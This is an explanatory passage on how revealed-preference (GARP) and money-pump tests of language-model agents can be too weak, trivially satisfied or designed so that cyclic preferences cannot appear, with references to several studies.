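| 4 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 98% |

Adding goods to a shopping test makes it weaker. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two shopping trips, in which about 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods and about 95% when there are three. Crawford and Tian prove that this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, if the number of trips stays the same and relative prices continue to vary. A violation requires at least one basket with spending heavily concentrated on particular goods, and somebody who spreads money at random over many goods rarely buys one. This helps explain why so few of the simulated shoppers in the grocery study by Echenique and colleagues violated GARP.

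Some published tests of language models reliably detect random choice. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which reports the GPT-3.5 test with two goods, found that 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 100 random agents that made 25 decisions each, and all four language models scored significantly higher than those agents. The models' good scores therefore weren't due to an easy test, but they could still reflect a fixed habit. An agent that always spends its whole budget on the first good satisfies GARP, and the 2023 paper raises the possibility that GPT's choices cluster at such extremes.

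An agent that accepted or refused each swap by flipping a coin would complete the $8 loop once in eight attempts on average, so a single completed loop in the ledger is weak evidence of anything. In 50 attempts, such an agent would complete about six loops. An agent that completed 40 would clearly not be choosing at random, and the experimenter could then use the other tests to look for the reason.

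### What assigned values can hide

When the prompt values the items at $30, $25 and $20, an agent needs only simple arithmetic to refuse to give up A. Its refusal shows that it can apply preferences written in its prompt, but it might still have cyclic preferences of its own that would guide it when the prompt assigns no values. To test for those, the experimenter has to describe the items without assigning values, find out which item the agent chooses from each pair, and then offer the swaps for a fee.

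*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) takes this approach in a market with ten GPT-5.2 agents, each given a description of its tolerance for risk but no formula for the value of an outcome. One reason given is that experimenters who work with people also have to accept whatever preferences their participants bring. The agents may behave more naturally this way, but without known values it is impossible to tell which trades were below reservation. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk mostly stayed out of the market, so the final experiment excluded them. The remaining agents' losses would be weak evidence of how a cautious agent trades.

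An experiment may also end before a cycle can appear. If the trading in the ledger had stopped when the agent reached A, the agent would have shown a $3 gain and no mistakes, even if it was ready to give up A a moment later. In the market that Struski and colleagues ran, buyers could never sell and nobody could trade more than once a round, so an agent with cyclic preferences could not reveal them. Andreoni and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in shopping tests, where no set of choices can violate GARP if the budget lines never cross.

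The direction of the loop matters too. An agent that prefers C to B, B to A and A to C also has cyclic preferences, but it would refuse the first offer in the ledger and keep its $50. To money-pump it, the counterpart would have to offer A for C, then B for A, then C for B.
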